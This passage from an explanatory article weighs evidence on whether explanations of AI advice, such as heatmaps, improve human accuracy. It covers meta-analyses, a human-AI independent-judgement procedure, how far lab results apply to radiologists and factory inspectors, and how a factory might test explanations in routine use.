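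The gain of 2.9 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is larger than Haag's average but compatible with it. Persuasion alone could account for about half of the gain. Explanations reduced the share of cases in which people disagreed with the AI from about 33% to 29%, a drop of about an eighth. The AI was about 12.5 points more accurate than people who saw no explanations, so switching a random eighth of the disagreements to the AI's answer would add about 1.6 points. Always following the AI's advice would have given 75% accuracy, higher than people achieved even with explanations.

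The third addition asks whether people should see the AI's advice at all. In *Beyond AI advice*, the researchers reanalysed existing data to test a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides. If a person is right with probability $h$, the AI is right with probability $p$, and everyone's mistakes are independent, the accuracy of this procedure is

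$$hp + h^2(1-p) + (1-h)\,p\,h$$

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with the right answer. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, the result is 92.8%, better than either alone. If people are only guessing, the result is 70%, much worse than the AI alone.

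Four of the datasets included explained AI advice, covering 16 kinds of explanation. Combining independent judgements was more accurate than giving people explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. Those last three all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time. For the dermatologists in the first melanoma study, combining judgements would have raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, while explained advice did no better than unexplained advice.

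The comparison put explained advice at a disadvantage, because it involved one person per case while the alternative sometimes needed two. Across the ten datasets in the full analysis, a second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases. The alternative's results were also only calculated from judgements that people had made for other purposes. Still, a hospital about to pay for explanations could reasonably ask whether a second reader for disputed cases would do more good.

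### Do the averages apply to inspectors and radiologists?

These averages come mostly from participants who were not professionals at work. At least 62% of the studies in Müller's review tested laypeople, usually online, and another 16% did not describe their participants. Only 9% tested experts in the subject of the images. Nearly 70% used images from general collections, which laypeople can classify easily. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, 164 of the 370 effects came from experiments with crowdworkers.

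Inspectors could check an explanation against knowledge that online participants lack. But experts also make fewer mistakes without help, so they have less to gain. The meta-analyses do not show which effect is larger. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers gained about as much from AI as other participants, but in 2026 they found that crowdworkers gained less. Both results are about AI assistance in general, not explanations.

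Haag also excluded studies that tested the same people with and without explanations, to avoid practice effects. This removes much of the evidence on experts, including the melanoma studies, because clinicians are expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers often test the same ones in both conditions. The search terms included "feature attribution" and the names of two methods for it, but not "heatmap" or "saliency map", so the search could have missed experiments that used only those words unless another article led to them.

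Haag also measured ordinary accuracy, which would hardly register an explanation that helped people find rare defects.

For all these reasons, 0.09 is not a good forecast for a particular factory or hospital. But the favourable trials with professionals do not refute it as an average. The heatmap improved balanced accuracy by about one standard deviation among the Siemens workers and half of one among the radiologists, which are very large effects by the standards of Haag's collection. Adding both trials to the collection would still raise the average by less than 0.02, because they are two small trials among 68 comparisons.

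The average covers many different settings, so it is compatible with a few large successes if most other attempts do little. Other trials with professionals have found little effect. In the trial of biased AI with 457 hospital clinicians, for example, heatmaps made no significant difference. Citing only the factory trial means choosing the most favourable case, in which workers could check each highlight against a photograph of a faultless board. A factory with the same kind of task has good reason to give that trial more weight than the average, but a hospital with a different task does not.

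### Evidence from routine use

Very little evidence compares explained and black-box AI in routine work. In the trials with Siemens workers, radiologists and dermatologists, participants' decisions did not affect any products or patients. None of the three reviews that deal with explanations in detail gives a separate estimate for routine work, although Haag's search included field experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks and set-ups researchers choose may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory.

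Short experiments also cannot show what happens after months of use. Inspectors might learn which highlights to ignore, stop reading the explanations, or come to depend on them and search less carefully when the display fails. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or whether people keep their skills.

A factory that already uses an AI could run the comparison by switching the heatmap on for randomly chosen shifts. If 1% of boards are defective and the heatmap raises the detection rate from 90% to 93%, the factory would need about 1,350 defective boards in each arm, or 270,000 boards in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It would need more if detection varies much between shifts. At ten seconds per board, inspecting 270,000 boards would take 750 hours, which a large plant could manage.

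Establishing the ground truth is harder. A factory learns about the defects its inspectors missed only if a later electrical test or a customer finds them. A hospital may have to follow patients for years to learn which X-rays it wrongly passed as clear.
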